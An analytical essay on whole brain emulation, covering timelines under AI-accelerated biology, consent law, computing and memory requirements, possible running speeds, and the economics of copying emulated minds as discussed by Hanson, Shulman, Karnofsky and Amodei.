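Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), was almost as optimistic about biology but much less so about emulation. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and used to build probes for recording neurons. He expects AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and neuroscience into 5 to 10 years. He calls uploading "almost certainly possible in principle", but thinks technological and societal challenges "likely put it outside the 5-10 year window".

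He doesn't explain what those challenges are, and his two predictions fit together awkwardly. If AI delivers at least 50 years of progress in that window, and people would have emulated a brain by 2064 without AI, emulation should arrive in that window too. Amodei may think that people would have taken much longer without AI, that laws and public opinion would hold the technology back, or that AI would speed up emulation less than other research.

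He does explain why he doubts that AI could fit a century of biology into one year. Experiments and new equipment take time, and researchers need a minimum number of attempts to learn what they can't work out by reasoning. A simple formula shows how much this matters. If people alone would need *W* years, AI can't hurry a share *f* of that time, and it does the rest *s* times faster, the project takes

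T = W × (f + (1 − f)/s)

With *W* at 40 years and *s* at 100:

| Share of the time that AI can't hurry | Years to the first emulation |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 4.4 |
| 25% | 10.3 |

The memo's timeline of about a year implies a share of around 2 per cent, and Amodei's implies about 25 per cent or more. Faster AI would hardly help in the last case, because the project would still take ten years even if *s* were a million.

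A low share is plausible because much of those 40 years would be spent raising money, training specialists, writing software, and running experiments one at a time that a richer project could run in parallel. But even the biology of a worm has surprised people who tried to emulate it, and each surprise could require another round of slow experiments. A few years therefore seems more likely than a few months, even with superintelligent AI.

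In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei mentions emulation again as a possible side effect of rapid progress in biology. He writes that emulated minds "might someday" free people from physical limits, but that they carry risks he finds "disquieting". The word "someday" does not suggest that he now expects emulation sooner than he did before.

### Evidence from recent biology

AI has already sped up one large task in biology. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts protein shapes that researchers would otherwise have to measure in a laboratory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says it has predicted more than 200 million structures, and estimates that matching this by experiment would, in some ways, have taken millions of researcher-years.

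But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had already measured. Tracing neurons is similar, because expert proofreaders have already produced many correct examples. Nobody has comparable data on update rules, so AI would need data from new experiments before it could learn to predict those rules.

Physical testing can also go faster when people badly want the result. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, much faster than usual, and he thinks two months might have been enough. An emulation project could move with the same urgency, but it would have to complete several slow stages in a row and perhaps repeat some of them.

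### Who would pay for emulation after AGI

The economic motive for emulation would mostly disappear once AI could do people's work. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky argued that emulated people could cause explosive economic growth by designing and building computers, and finding the materials and energy to run them, so that more emulated people could exist. If AGI came first, it could do the same work, and the memo predicts it would do so far more cheaply. Employers would then have little reason to fund emulation, and the remaining customers would be people who wanted a particular human mind to exist.

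The most obvious customer for brain emulation is someone who doesn't want to die. Families might accept an imitation, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts demand for convincing imitations of dead relatives. These could be trained on messages and videos, without a brain scan. They wouldn't help a person who hoped to survive, because they would lack most of that person's memories.

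Better medicine would compete with emulation for these customers. Amodei guesses that AI-driven biology could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. A healthy person who expected another 80 years would have little reason to volunteer for a new and destructive procedure. People with diseases that medicine still couldn't cure would have more reason, but some of those diseases damage the brain. Amodei thinks existing damage from Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse, and an emulation would copy that damage.

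Some people might want emulation to gain greater abilities, especially if they felt they were falling behind AI. New biological treatments might be an alternative here too, since Amodei expects them to improve people's thinking and mood. Emulation would appeal most to people who wanted changes that no living brain could support, such as thinking several times faster.

Interest in preserving brains is small so far. In 2018 MIT Technology Review reported that 25 people had each paid the start-up Nectome a refundable $10,000 deposit to have their brains preserved in the hope of being uploaded later. A working emulation would attract many more people, but most could not afford an early one.

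The first emulation may not need a mass market, though. Amodei puts the largest personal fortune at roughly $700 billion and thinks AI could push some fortunes well into the trillions. A person with $700 billion could pay for a $10 billion project using 1.4 per cent of their fortune.

Later scans would be cheaper because the microscopes could be reused. If 64,000 microscopes together scanned four brains a year and lasted three to five years, they could scan 12 to 20 people. The microscope parts would then cost between $160 million and $530 million per person, not counting staff or the computers to run the emulation.

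### Consent and the law

In most countries, consent is not a legal defence for killing someone. A team that began preserving a healthy volunteer's brain would therefore probably be committing homicide, even if the emulation later approved of the procedure.

Laws on assisted dying only partly solve this problem. Nectome hoped to use California's law, which lets terminally ill adults take a lethal drug prescribed by a doctor. But patients must take the drug themselves, and the law doesn't clearly allow technicians to pump preservatives through someone who is still alive. Canada and the Netherlands let doctors end a patient's life in some circumstances, so their rules might be easier to adapt. A team could avoid the legal problem by waiting until the patient was legally dead, but brain cells begin to deteriorate within minutes of losing oxygen.

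AI could draft a new law in seconds, but it couldn't make a parliament vote any sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that political institutions often follow rigid schedules and could fall behind as technology accelerates. Slow lawmaking would delay emulation less than one might expect, because a wealthy project would need only one country to permit it.

The first volunteer would also have to consent to an outcome that nobody could describe in advance. The memo warns that an emulation with slightly wrong update rules might be effectively drunk or insane. The volunteer would be gone, and the project team would have to decide what to do with a confused mind that remembered agreeing to the scan.

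Karnofsky sketched some protections in *Digital People FAQ*, as part of an imagined future in which regulators had prepared well:

- only adults could have their brains copied;
- each emulated person would start with a prepaid contract that kept them running until at least 100 years after the original's birth;
- the owner of the computer could not make significant changes to their surroundings without their consent;
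- the owner would have to stop running any emulated person who asked to stop existing.

He contrasted this with a world in which whoever owned the computer could run whatever they liked on it, including copies of people forced to work or suffer experiments. The right to stop would matter most if an early emulation went wrong, but a badly impaired emulation might be unable to ask to be stopped. Someone else would need the authority to decide for it, as relatives and doctors do for an unconscious patient.

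People who died before the technology was ready could have their brains preserved and leave instructions to be scanned only after other emulations had run safely for years, so a slow start would do them little harm. But preservation might lose something an emulation needs, and nobody can check that until an emulation works.

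## Computing power and the speed of an emulated mind

A project with a scanned brain and working update rules would still need a computer to run the emulation, and the size of that computer would depend mainly on how much biological detail the model includes. The computer's speed would determine whether an emulated person thought more slowly than a living one, at the same pace, or faster.

### Counting the operations

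A brain model moves forward in short steps. If the computer updates every neuron and every synapse at each step, the work comes to

operations per second = steps per second × (neurons × operations per neuron + synapses × operations per synapse)

Detailed models often advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per simulated second. The 2008 roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute used this step length because ion channels open in about that time.

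Zanichelli and colleagues work out a moderately detailed case. Each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and each synapse weakens or strengthens briefly with use. A neuron then takes about 345 operations per step and a synapse takes eight:

- 86 billion neurons × 345 × 10,000 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- 170 trillion synapses × 8 × 10,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

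Synapses account for 98 per cent of the total, so simplifying the neurons barely reduces it. The case leaves out long-term learning, neuromodulators and glia.

The roadmap's estimates show how much the level of detail matters:

| Level | What the computer updates | Steps per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10¹³ connections between groups of neurons | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 10¹⁵ connections between spiking neurons | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
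| 5 | 10¹⁶ voltages, currents and similar quantities | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | 10¹⁸ chemical concentrations | 10,000 | 10²⁵ |
| 10 | 10²⁵ single molecules | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

The computing requirements for levels 4 to 6, which most of the roadmap's workshop participants favoured, differ by a factor of up to ten million. The 2025 case includes ion channels, as level 5 does, but needs about 700 times less computing, mainly because it gives each neuron five compartments, while the roadmap gave each some 10,000. Nobody knows which number is closer to what an emulation needs.

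The roadmap also forecast when a project with $1 billion to spend would have computers fast enough for level 4. One of its two trends gave 2008 and the other gave 2023. The later date was about right. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of such machines at $600 million.

### Matching a brain's abilities

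A much lower figure, 10¹⁵ operations a second, often appears in discussions of AI. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and concluded that this was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10 per cent.

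Carlsmith's estimate concerns inputs and outputs. One of his example tasks is to read a description of a difficult software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. A program could do that without containing anything like a neuron, let alone one person's memories. Carlsmith also assumes that the right software exists and that the computer has enough memory.

The two figures differ by a factor of 14,000 but don't conflict, because Carlsmith's applies to AGI, which only has to perform the tasks a brain can, while the larger one applies to a model that also reproduces how the brain performs them. The gap suggests that much of the detail in an emulation may be unnecessary for intelligent behaviour, but it doesn't show which parts a modeller could remove without changing the person.

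### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 67 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second. Dividing 1.4 × 10¹⁹ by that speed gives the 2026 memo's starting point of about 209,000 chips.

The H100 is about 15 times faster at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what AI models do, than at ordinary arithmetic. Brain models can't use that extra speed because their connections are sparse and irregular. Zanichelli and colleagues use the faster figure when they suggest that xAI's Colossus cluster, then 100,000 H100s, could emulate a human brain. At the speed of ordinary arithmetic, those chips would provide only about half the computing power that the detailed case requires.

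The 209,000 chips would be enough only if they never had to wait for data. Each synapse takes about 16 bytes to store, so reading all 170 trillion of them 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so the job would need nine million chips. If clever programming cut the traffic tenfold, it would still need 900,000.

The problem has grown worse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while over the same interval memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates make arithmetic about 59,000 times faster, memory 110 times faster and links 29 times faster.

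### From 200,000 chips to 20,000

The memo gets to a smaller computer by changing four things.

First, the computer updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If neurons fire once a second on average, a spike reaches a given synapse in only one of every 10,000 time steps. Calculating how the synapse has changed since its last spike takes about 100 operations, while updating it at every step for a second takes 80,000. This is an 800-fold saving per synapse, but the whole model gains much less because the neurons still need regular updates and the data is scattered around memory. The memo assumes a gain of 10- to 50-fold.

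Second, it adds long-term learning, which doubles the arithmetic needed and raises the memory from 2.7 to about 5 petabytes. Third, it stores many values in 16 bits instead of 32, which doubles the chips' arithmetic speed and cuts the memory to 3.5 petabytes. Finally, in two of its three cases, it deletes the weakest synapses.

| Case | Gain from updating synapses only on spikes | Synapses deleted | Memory needed | H100 chips |
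|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 10-fold | None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 |
| Central | 25-fold | A moderate share | 2 petabytes | 20,000 |
| Optimistic | 50-fold | A large share | 1 petabyte | 10,000 |

Memory capacity, at 80 gigabytes per H100, sets the number of chips in every row. According to the memo, 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic, but that figure seems to count the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice, and 10,000 is closer. That is still below the 20,000 chips the memo's central case needs for memory.

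The riskiest assumption is that synapses can be deleted. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model, and a synapse that is weak on the day of the scan might hold part of a memory or grow stronger later. The saving from using 16-bit values is uncertain too. If the values that track learning have to stay at 32 bits, the model needs about 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips, which is worse than the pessimistic case. But newer chips hold more. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so about 12,000 could store 3.5 petabytes.

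### The largest runs so far

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022; journal version 2024), Lu, Du and colleagues simulated 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. When neurons fired about 30 times a second on average, one second of brain activity took 118.8 seconds to compute, hence the often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time. At seven spikes a second, still a higher rate than in a resting cortex, it took 65 seconds. The run covered about five minutes of brain time, according to Asimov Press.

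The Fudan model is far simpler than the detailed case. It runs in one-millisecond time steps, has no signal delays and can't learn. Its neurons average about 550 synapses each, roughly a quarter of the usual human figure. Lu and colleagues say they kept the number low partly because of the speed of memory and communication.

Its wiring is based on MRI scans of one of the paper's authors, not on a connectome. The team divided his brain into about 24,000 blocks, averaging 3.6 million neurons each. The scans gave a rough probability that any two blocks were connected, though they can't show which way signals travel. Software then drew the individual connections at random.

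Lu and colleagues tuned the model until its simulated blood-flow signals matched the author's resting brain scans, with a correlation of 0.93. This match is weak evidence that the model works like his brain, because they had fitted it to those same signals. When he viewed and rated pictures, the average correlation was 0.53.

A larger run followed in September 2026, when Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They report a speed of 24.4 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about 1 per cent of the nodes' peak, but do not compare the simulation's speed with that of a living brain. Messages between processors averaged only 357 bytes, while the network works best with messages of several thousand bytes.

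CerebroSim can also save memory in a way that wouldn't work for an emulated person. Its connections are random and never change, so the computer can regenerate them from a short formula whenever it needs them. In tests on part of the model, regenerating connections and using a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent of its original level. A real person's synapses follow no such formula, and learning would keep changing them.

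Feng and colleagues also cite a 2025 simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It had far fewer neurons than the human-sized models, but each neuron was simulated in more detail.

### How fast an emulation could run

A model running at the speed of a living brain has 100 microseconds to complete each 0.1-millisecond step. To run N times faster, it has to finish each step in 100/N microseconds.

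In the memo's central case, each of the 20,000 chips handles 4.3 million neurons. At 345 operations per neuron and 130 trillion 16-bit operations a second, updating them takes

4.3 million × 345 / 130 trillion = 11 microseconds

That caps the speed at about nine times a living brain's, and running at the cap would leave no time for anything else. At five times, each step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves nine microseconds for updating synapses and sending spikes between chips. The memo's estimate of the top speed is therefore about five times a living brain's.

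The cap of nine is a budget limit, though, not a physical one. With 200,000 chips, each would simulate a tenth as many neurons and could update them in about one microsecond. The memo uses 20,000 because more chips would make each emulated person more expensive.

Communication is harder to speed up by spending more. At 100 times the speed of a living brain, each step of the emulation lasts one microsecond. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross a single link, and light travels about 200 metres through optical fibre in that time. If every chip has to receive messages from the others before it starts the next step, the emulation cannot reach 100 times brain speed.

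But chips don't always have to wait for one another at every step. Signals in a brain take time to arrive, so each part of a model can run on its own for as long as the shortest delay, as Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*. In CerebroSim, the average message had 76 steps to reach its destination, though some had only one. If engineers could arrange the neurons so that every signal between chips had at least a millisecond of brain time to arrive, a one-microsecond link would allow speeds approaching 1,000 times real time. This would be difficult, because neighbouring neurons exchange signals quickly, and a brain spread over thousands of chips has many neighbouring neurons on different chips.

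### Hardware for a faster mind

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected a typical emulated person to run about a thousand times faster than a living one. He reasoned that a brain's work divides easily among many processors, so doubling the speed should take roughly twice the hardware. That may hold for arithmetic, but adding chips doesn't shorten the delays between them, because it lengthens the distances signals must travel.

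Researchers have achieved high speeds only with small circuits. Their standard test is a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with about 77,000 point neurons and 300 million synapses. The table uses figures collected by Schöfmann and colleagues. Speed is simulated time divided by real time, so a living brain has a speed of 1.

| Hardware | Year | Speed relative to a living brain |
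|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, a computer built for brain models | 2019 | 1 |
| Conventional processors | 2022 | 1.9 |
| One graphics card | 2023 | 3.7 |
| 35 boards with reconfigurable chips | 2023 | 20 |
| Four Graphcore chips | 2026 | 22.7 |

Graphcore's chips are fast at this because each processing core has its own small memory beside it. But the top speed fell to 15.6 with eight chips instead of four, because the extra communication took more time than the extra processors saved. Researchers hope to reach 100.

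At four chips per 300 million synapses, emulating a human brain would take 2.3 million chips. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule for each spike delivered to a synapse. If each synapse received one spike per second, the emulation would draw 2.2 megawatts at normal speed, compared with 20 watts for a living brain. At 1,000 times normal speed, it would draw 2.2 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

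Intel's Hala Point, a system of chips designed for spiking networks, is much larger. It holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and Intel said in 2024 that it could run them all 20 times faster than a brain. But it has only about 110 synapses per neuron, and the chips limit how neurons can behave and the precision of synapse strengths.

Analogue hardware avoids time steps. In BrainScaleS-2, a research chip from Heidelberg, each neuron is a small electrical circuit whose voltage follows the same kind of equation as a cell membrane's. The circuit is designed to respond about 1,000 times faster, so a change that takes 20 milliseconds in a cell takes 20 microseconds on the chip. This matches Hanson's speed, but a chip has only 131,072 synapses, with 256 for each neuron circuit. The square-millimetre test would need more than 2,000 chips, and a human brain would need about 1.3 billion.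 Spikes would still have to travel between those chips over a network, and they would arrive about a thousand times as often as in a biological brain.

Simpler models are the third possibility. A point neuron needs at most four operations per step instead of 345, which would cut the 11 microseconds of arithmetic to about 0.13. Longer steps would also help with communication. With the Fudan model's one-millisecond steps, a computer running 100 times faster than a brain would have ten microseconds for each step. But Lu and colleagues found that steps of this length caused voltage errors of about 5 per cent within a second, which grew over longer runs. Training a smaller network to imitate the emulation might save more computation, but it would risk further loss of accuracy.

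On present hardware, an early emulation would probably run at between a fraction of normal speed and a few times normal speed. Reaching 1,000 times normal speed would take a new kind of machine that packed its processors closely together and kept petabytes of memory right beside them. Advanced AI might design one, and nothing in physics clearly rules it out, since electrical signals travel about a million times faster in wires than in nerves.

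### Living at high speed

An emulated person running at five times normal speed would go through five hours of thought in an hour. Everything in the physical world would seem to take longer:

| Event | At 5 times normal speed | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| A cup falls from a table (0.4 seconds) | 2 seconds | Nearly 7 minutes |
| A colleague spends a minute answering a question | 5 minutes | 17 hours |
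| An office is open for eight hours | 40 hours | 11 months |
| Neurons mature in a dish for three months | 15 months | 250 years |

An emulated mind running at five times normal speed would find conversation with a living person tedious but possible, while at 1,000 times it would be more like exchanging letters. Distance would also limit conversation between fast minds. A delay of a tenth of a second feels almost immediate to a person, but for a mind running 1,000 times faster, the equivalent delay is a ten-thousandth of a second of clock time. A signal in optical fibre travels about 20 kilometres in that time, so two such minds could converse easily only if they were within about 10 kilometres of each other.

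The computer could slow emulated people down for a meeting with a living person or pause them until an experiment finished, so they wouldn't have to sit through every delay. A paused scientist would experience no wait between results, but the experiments would take just as long in calendar time. High speed would therefore help most with work that depends little on the outside world, such as mathematics or programming.

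A fast mind would also need surroundings that ran at its speed. The roadmap estimates that a virtual world convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second at normal speed. At 1,000 times that speed it would take several times 10¹⁷, about as much as running the brain itself at normal speed in the memo's central case. A cruder world would need less computing power, but the roadmap warns that people might find it confining.

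Running an emulation faster would also make errors in its update rules show up sooner. If an emulated person's character began to change noticeably after a year of their own time, then at 1,000 times normal speed the change would appear in under nine hours, perhaps before anyone outside thought to check.

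## Copying emulated people

A thousand copies of an emulated person could run at normal speed on a thousand computers of the kind that runs one, whereas running one person a thousand times faster would require a new kind of computer. An emulation is a very large set of numbers, so anyone with a second suitable computer could make a copy by loading the same numbers into it. If each of 20,000 chips sent 80 gigabytes to a matching chip over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, the copy would be ready to run in about two seconds.

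### What copying makes possible

At first the two copies have the same memories, skills and plans, and each remembers having been the original. They would stay identical only if the software contained no randomness and both received exactly the same inputs. Their thoughts and then their memories begin to diverge as soon as one reads an email that the other doesn't, and over months or years their habits and loyalties may diverge too. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumes that minds are too complicated for anyone to reorganise usefully. If so, the copies could not be merged again, and one that learned something useful would have to explain it to the other.

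Copying would make training much cheaper, because a hospital could train one surgeon and run a thousand copies. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson imagined employers training a few workers intensely and then copying only the best.

An employer could also make a copy for a single task. Hanson calls these copies "spurs" and expects many to last about an hour of their own time. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he describes a plumber who remembers 20 years of working two hours a day. In fact, a thousand copies of him start work each day, each does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. Together they do 2,000 hours of plumbing, and only the one who continues needs an evening off and a night's sleep, so about 99 per cent of the computing time is spent on work. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut labour costs by a factor of two or three. The drawback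 is that the experience of the other 999 copies is lost each day.

Shulman (2010) notes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that people work much better at some moments than at others, depending on how tired, bored or distracted they are. An employer could regularly save an emulated worker's state, find the state in which they worked best, and start a short-lived copy from it for each short task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

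Hanson expects emulated people to be able to afford an archive copy for every five minutes of their lives. But at $20 per terabyte a month, a common cloud price, a 2-petabyte copy would cost $40,000 a month to keep. Saving this often would be affordable only if each new file recorded only the changes since the last one.

Copies could also divide up a problem. In Hanson's example, a designer sketches a large system, then splits into copies who each work out one part with the same overall plan in mind. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky suggests that someone could try hundreds of approaches to a problem at once, then make many copies of whoever succeeded. But copies of one person share that person's blind spots, so agreement among a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand different experts.

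One of Hanson's stranger ideas is to keep a secret by deleting the copies who hear it. Suppose a president wants to start a war for reasons she can't reveal, and a citizen doubts her. A copy of each goes into a sealed computer, where the president's copy explains the reasons. The citizen's copy sends out only a yes or no, and both copies are then deleted. The citizen learns whether the reasons convinced a copy made from him an hour earlier, but not what they were.

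### Hanson's economy

Hanson starts from the assumption that emulations are cheap, then applies standard economics one step at a time.

His first step is that factories could make labour. Today they can turn out machines quickly, but extra machines are of limited use without extra workers. A common textbook formula shows why:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent on labour matches the two-thirds of income that, according to Hanson, rich countries pay directly as wages. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 per cent, while doubling both capital and labour doubles it. Rich economies therefore grow mainly by improving their technology. An economy that could manufacture workers could grow just by adding more workers and capital.

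Wages then fall as people make more copies. Suppose an emulated accountant earns $50 an hour and the hardware costs $5 an hour to rent. Whoever runs another copy makes $45 an hour, so people keep adding copies until falling wages or rising rents close the gap. Hanson expects almost all wages to come within a factor of four of the hardware cost once projects have scanned about 1,000 people who can compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. He calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth keeps people close to subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib, calls Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological people but agrees that it would suit minds that anyone can copy like software.

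Even poor emulated people wouldn't have to be hungry or ill, and virtual food and beautiful virtual houses would cost them almost nothing. But they couldn't afford much leisure, because every hour of it would use hardware that someone has to pay for. Hanson imagines them working perhaps 12 hours a day.

Biological people would lose their wages too. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first raise wages by making the remaining human jobs more valuable, and later lower them by taking over those jobs. Cars did both on a small scale, raising machinists' pay and lowering saddle makers' pay. Hanson expects people who own shares or land to become rich very quickly as the economy grows. He warns that people who own little besides their ability to work could starve unless they arrange insurance or some form of sharing beforehand.

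Most workers would be copies of a few people. An employer who can hire unlimited copies of the best accountant has little reason to hire the tenth best. Hanson calls the copies of one person a clan and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Their members would be as exceptional as today's Nobel laureates and Olympic champions.

On Econlib (2016), Caplan used this step to argue against much of the rest of the book. Hanson expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people, yet he often predicts how emulations would behave from how people typically behave. Caplan thinks employers would choose humble workaholics who had little personal life and served without complaint. Hanson does expect emulated people to be unusually hard-working and agreeable, but Caplan's objection still weakens Hanson's more detailed predictions about love, politics and religion,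 since employers could select against almost any trait that interfered with work.

Finally, the economy grows extraordinarily fast. Hanson's estimate in the book is that it would double every few weeks. One basis for this is the time that factories need today to produce their own mass in goods. The other is a pattern in history:

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the era before |
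|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | 3 weeks to 3 months | 60- to 250-fold |

Hanson's article for IEEE Spectrum gives the last range as a week to a month, but his own figures imply a slower range, from 22 days (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). Two past transitions are also very little evidence for a third. The factory estimate is more concrete, but it leaves out anything that can't grow as fast. If the economy doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times larger after a year, and all of that growth would need sites, metals and electricity. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it.

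His forecast also depends on several assumptions about the world in which emulations arrive:

- emulations are cheap to make and run;
- owners can copy, pause, erase or speed them up, but can barely edit them;
- markets are competitive and governments do little to restrict copying;
- other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability.

A law limiting copying would keep wages up, but Hanson thinks it would need strong global enforcement because breaking it would be so profitable.

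### Shulman's superorganisms

Many of the most profitable uses of copying require emulated people to accept deletion. Shulman argued that competition would therefore favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

Such a group could start every task with a copy of a worker saved at their best moment, and delete that copy afterwards without resistance. It could also improve its members by experiment. Thousands of copies would each try a different way of learning a subject, and the group would use the most successful as the template for the next generation and delete the others. An ordinary person might volunteer for the experiment but would be much less likely to accept being deleted, as most of the copies would be.

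Superorganisms could also place unusual trust in their members. A group could test one saved state exhaustively, including in staged situations where betrayal seemed advantageous, and then run only copies of that state. Since experience might change a copy's values, the group would replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state after a short period of work.

Even small advantages would matter, because wages in Hanson's economy barely cover the rent on hardware. If a superorganism produced 10 per cent more per hour than its rivals, it could offer 10 per cent more for the same computers, and rivals who depended on their wages could no longer afford the hardware they run on. A country that banned superorganisms might protect its citizens for a while, but it would risk falling behind a country that didn't.

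Shulman gives the example of a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever side strikes first destroys the other completely but loses 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90 per cent chance of death if their side struck first. A superorganism would lose copies that it could replace once it had built new hardware, so threats of retaliation would deter it far less.

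More people might join such a group than one would expect. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Competition could start with only a few such people, since one of them could be copied a million times.

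Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that contracts and property rights could deliver most of the same gains. Before copying herself, a worker could agree that each copy would begin with certain resources and end when it could no longer cover its costs. He also pointed out that evolution and human institutions have produced strong loyalty in small groups, but much less in large ones. A group that kept returning to one saved state would lose what its copies had learned in different jobs, because it couldn't combine their experience in a single mind.

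Hanson's argument is more persuasive for an ordinary labour market, where a court can enforce a contract, but Shulman's is more persuasive where no court has authority, as in war or espionage. Hanson accepts that cooperation brings especially large gains in war. Neither Hanson nor Shulman shows that superorganisms would grow to the size of a civilisation.

Shulman also thought superorganisms might make the world safer. Two rival states could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams of copies from each side. The teams could examine everything, report only violations, and then be reset to their saved states, so no inspector would take home military secrets. A dictator could use the same method to staff a police force whose officers never changed their minds, with one officer for every other resident.

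### Competing with AI

Hanson and Shulman both expected emulated people to do most of the world's work. Hanson had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their field had come towards human ability in that time, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way. At that rate, AI would take two to four centuries in all to reach human ability. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that if emulations arrived when half the remaining progress had been made, AI might catch up after the economy had doubled ten more times, which would take ten months at one doubling a month. AI has since advanced much faster than the researchers' answers implied, and AGI now looks likely to arrive before emulations, in which case the first emulated workers would have to compete with it immediately.

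An emulated person who needs 20,000 H100 chips would cost $40,000 an hour to run if each chip rents for $2 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year rentals rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which would put the total between $34,000 and $47,000. At the $2 price, an hour of human-equivalent work would cost $40,000 if the emulation runs at human speed and $8,000 if it runs at five times that speed, while a senior professional costs an employer about $200 an hour.

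The cost has to fall by a factor of 40 to 200, or 5.3 to 7.6 halvings, to match the professional's. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Its older estimate for the leading graphics chips is 2.95 years.

| Time for cost to halve | Years to reach $200 from $8,000 | Years to reach $200 from $40,000 |
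|---|---|---|
| 1.4 years | 7 | 11 |
| 1.7 years | 9 | 13 |
| 2.3 years | 12 | 18 |
| 2.95 years | 16 | 23 |

These times may be too short. Epoch AI measures peak arithmetic, whereas an emulation needs so many chips mainly for their memory. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. But better software might fit an emulation onto fewer chips, which would help at least as much as cheaper hardware.

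The size of each copy's computer also limits how many emulated people could exist. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, so the chips for one emulated person would cost about $520 million. Hanson guessed in his IEEE Spectrum article that the millionth copy might cost a few thousand dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped AI chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If their memory kept pace with their computing power, those chips could run about 100 emulated people at normal speed.

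AI would keep getting cheaper while emulations caught up. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates a fall of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Even at 5-fold a year, the same AI work becomes 25 times cheaper in two years, while chips at Epoch AI's central rate become only about 2.2 times cheaper. AI gains more than emulations because its developers can replace the whole model with a smaller one that does the same job, while an emulation's developers have to keep whatever makes it that particular person.

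SemiAnalysis says it pays around $5 per million tokens (word fragments) to use AI models. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens. If the model used another 97,000 tokens to think, the memo would cost 50 cents. An emulated person who spent three hours of their own time on the memo would cost $24,000 to $120,000 today, and $600 even at the professional's rate.

By Hanson's reasoning, competition pushes the pay for a task towards the cost of the cheapest worker who can do it. If that worker is an AI, most emulated people couldn't earn enough to rent their hardware. The selection pressure Shulman describes would also weaken, because there would be few emulated workers to select among. AI systems could be copied, tested and deleted at much lower cost than emulations.

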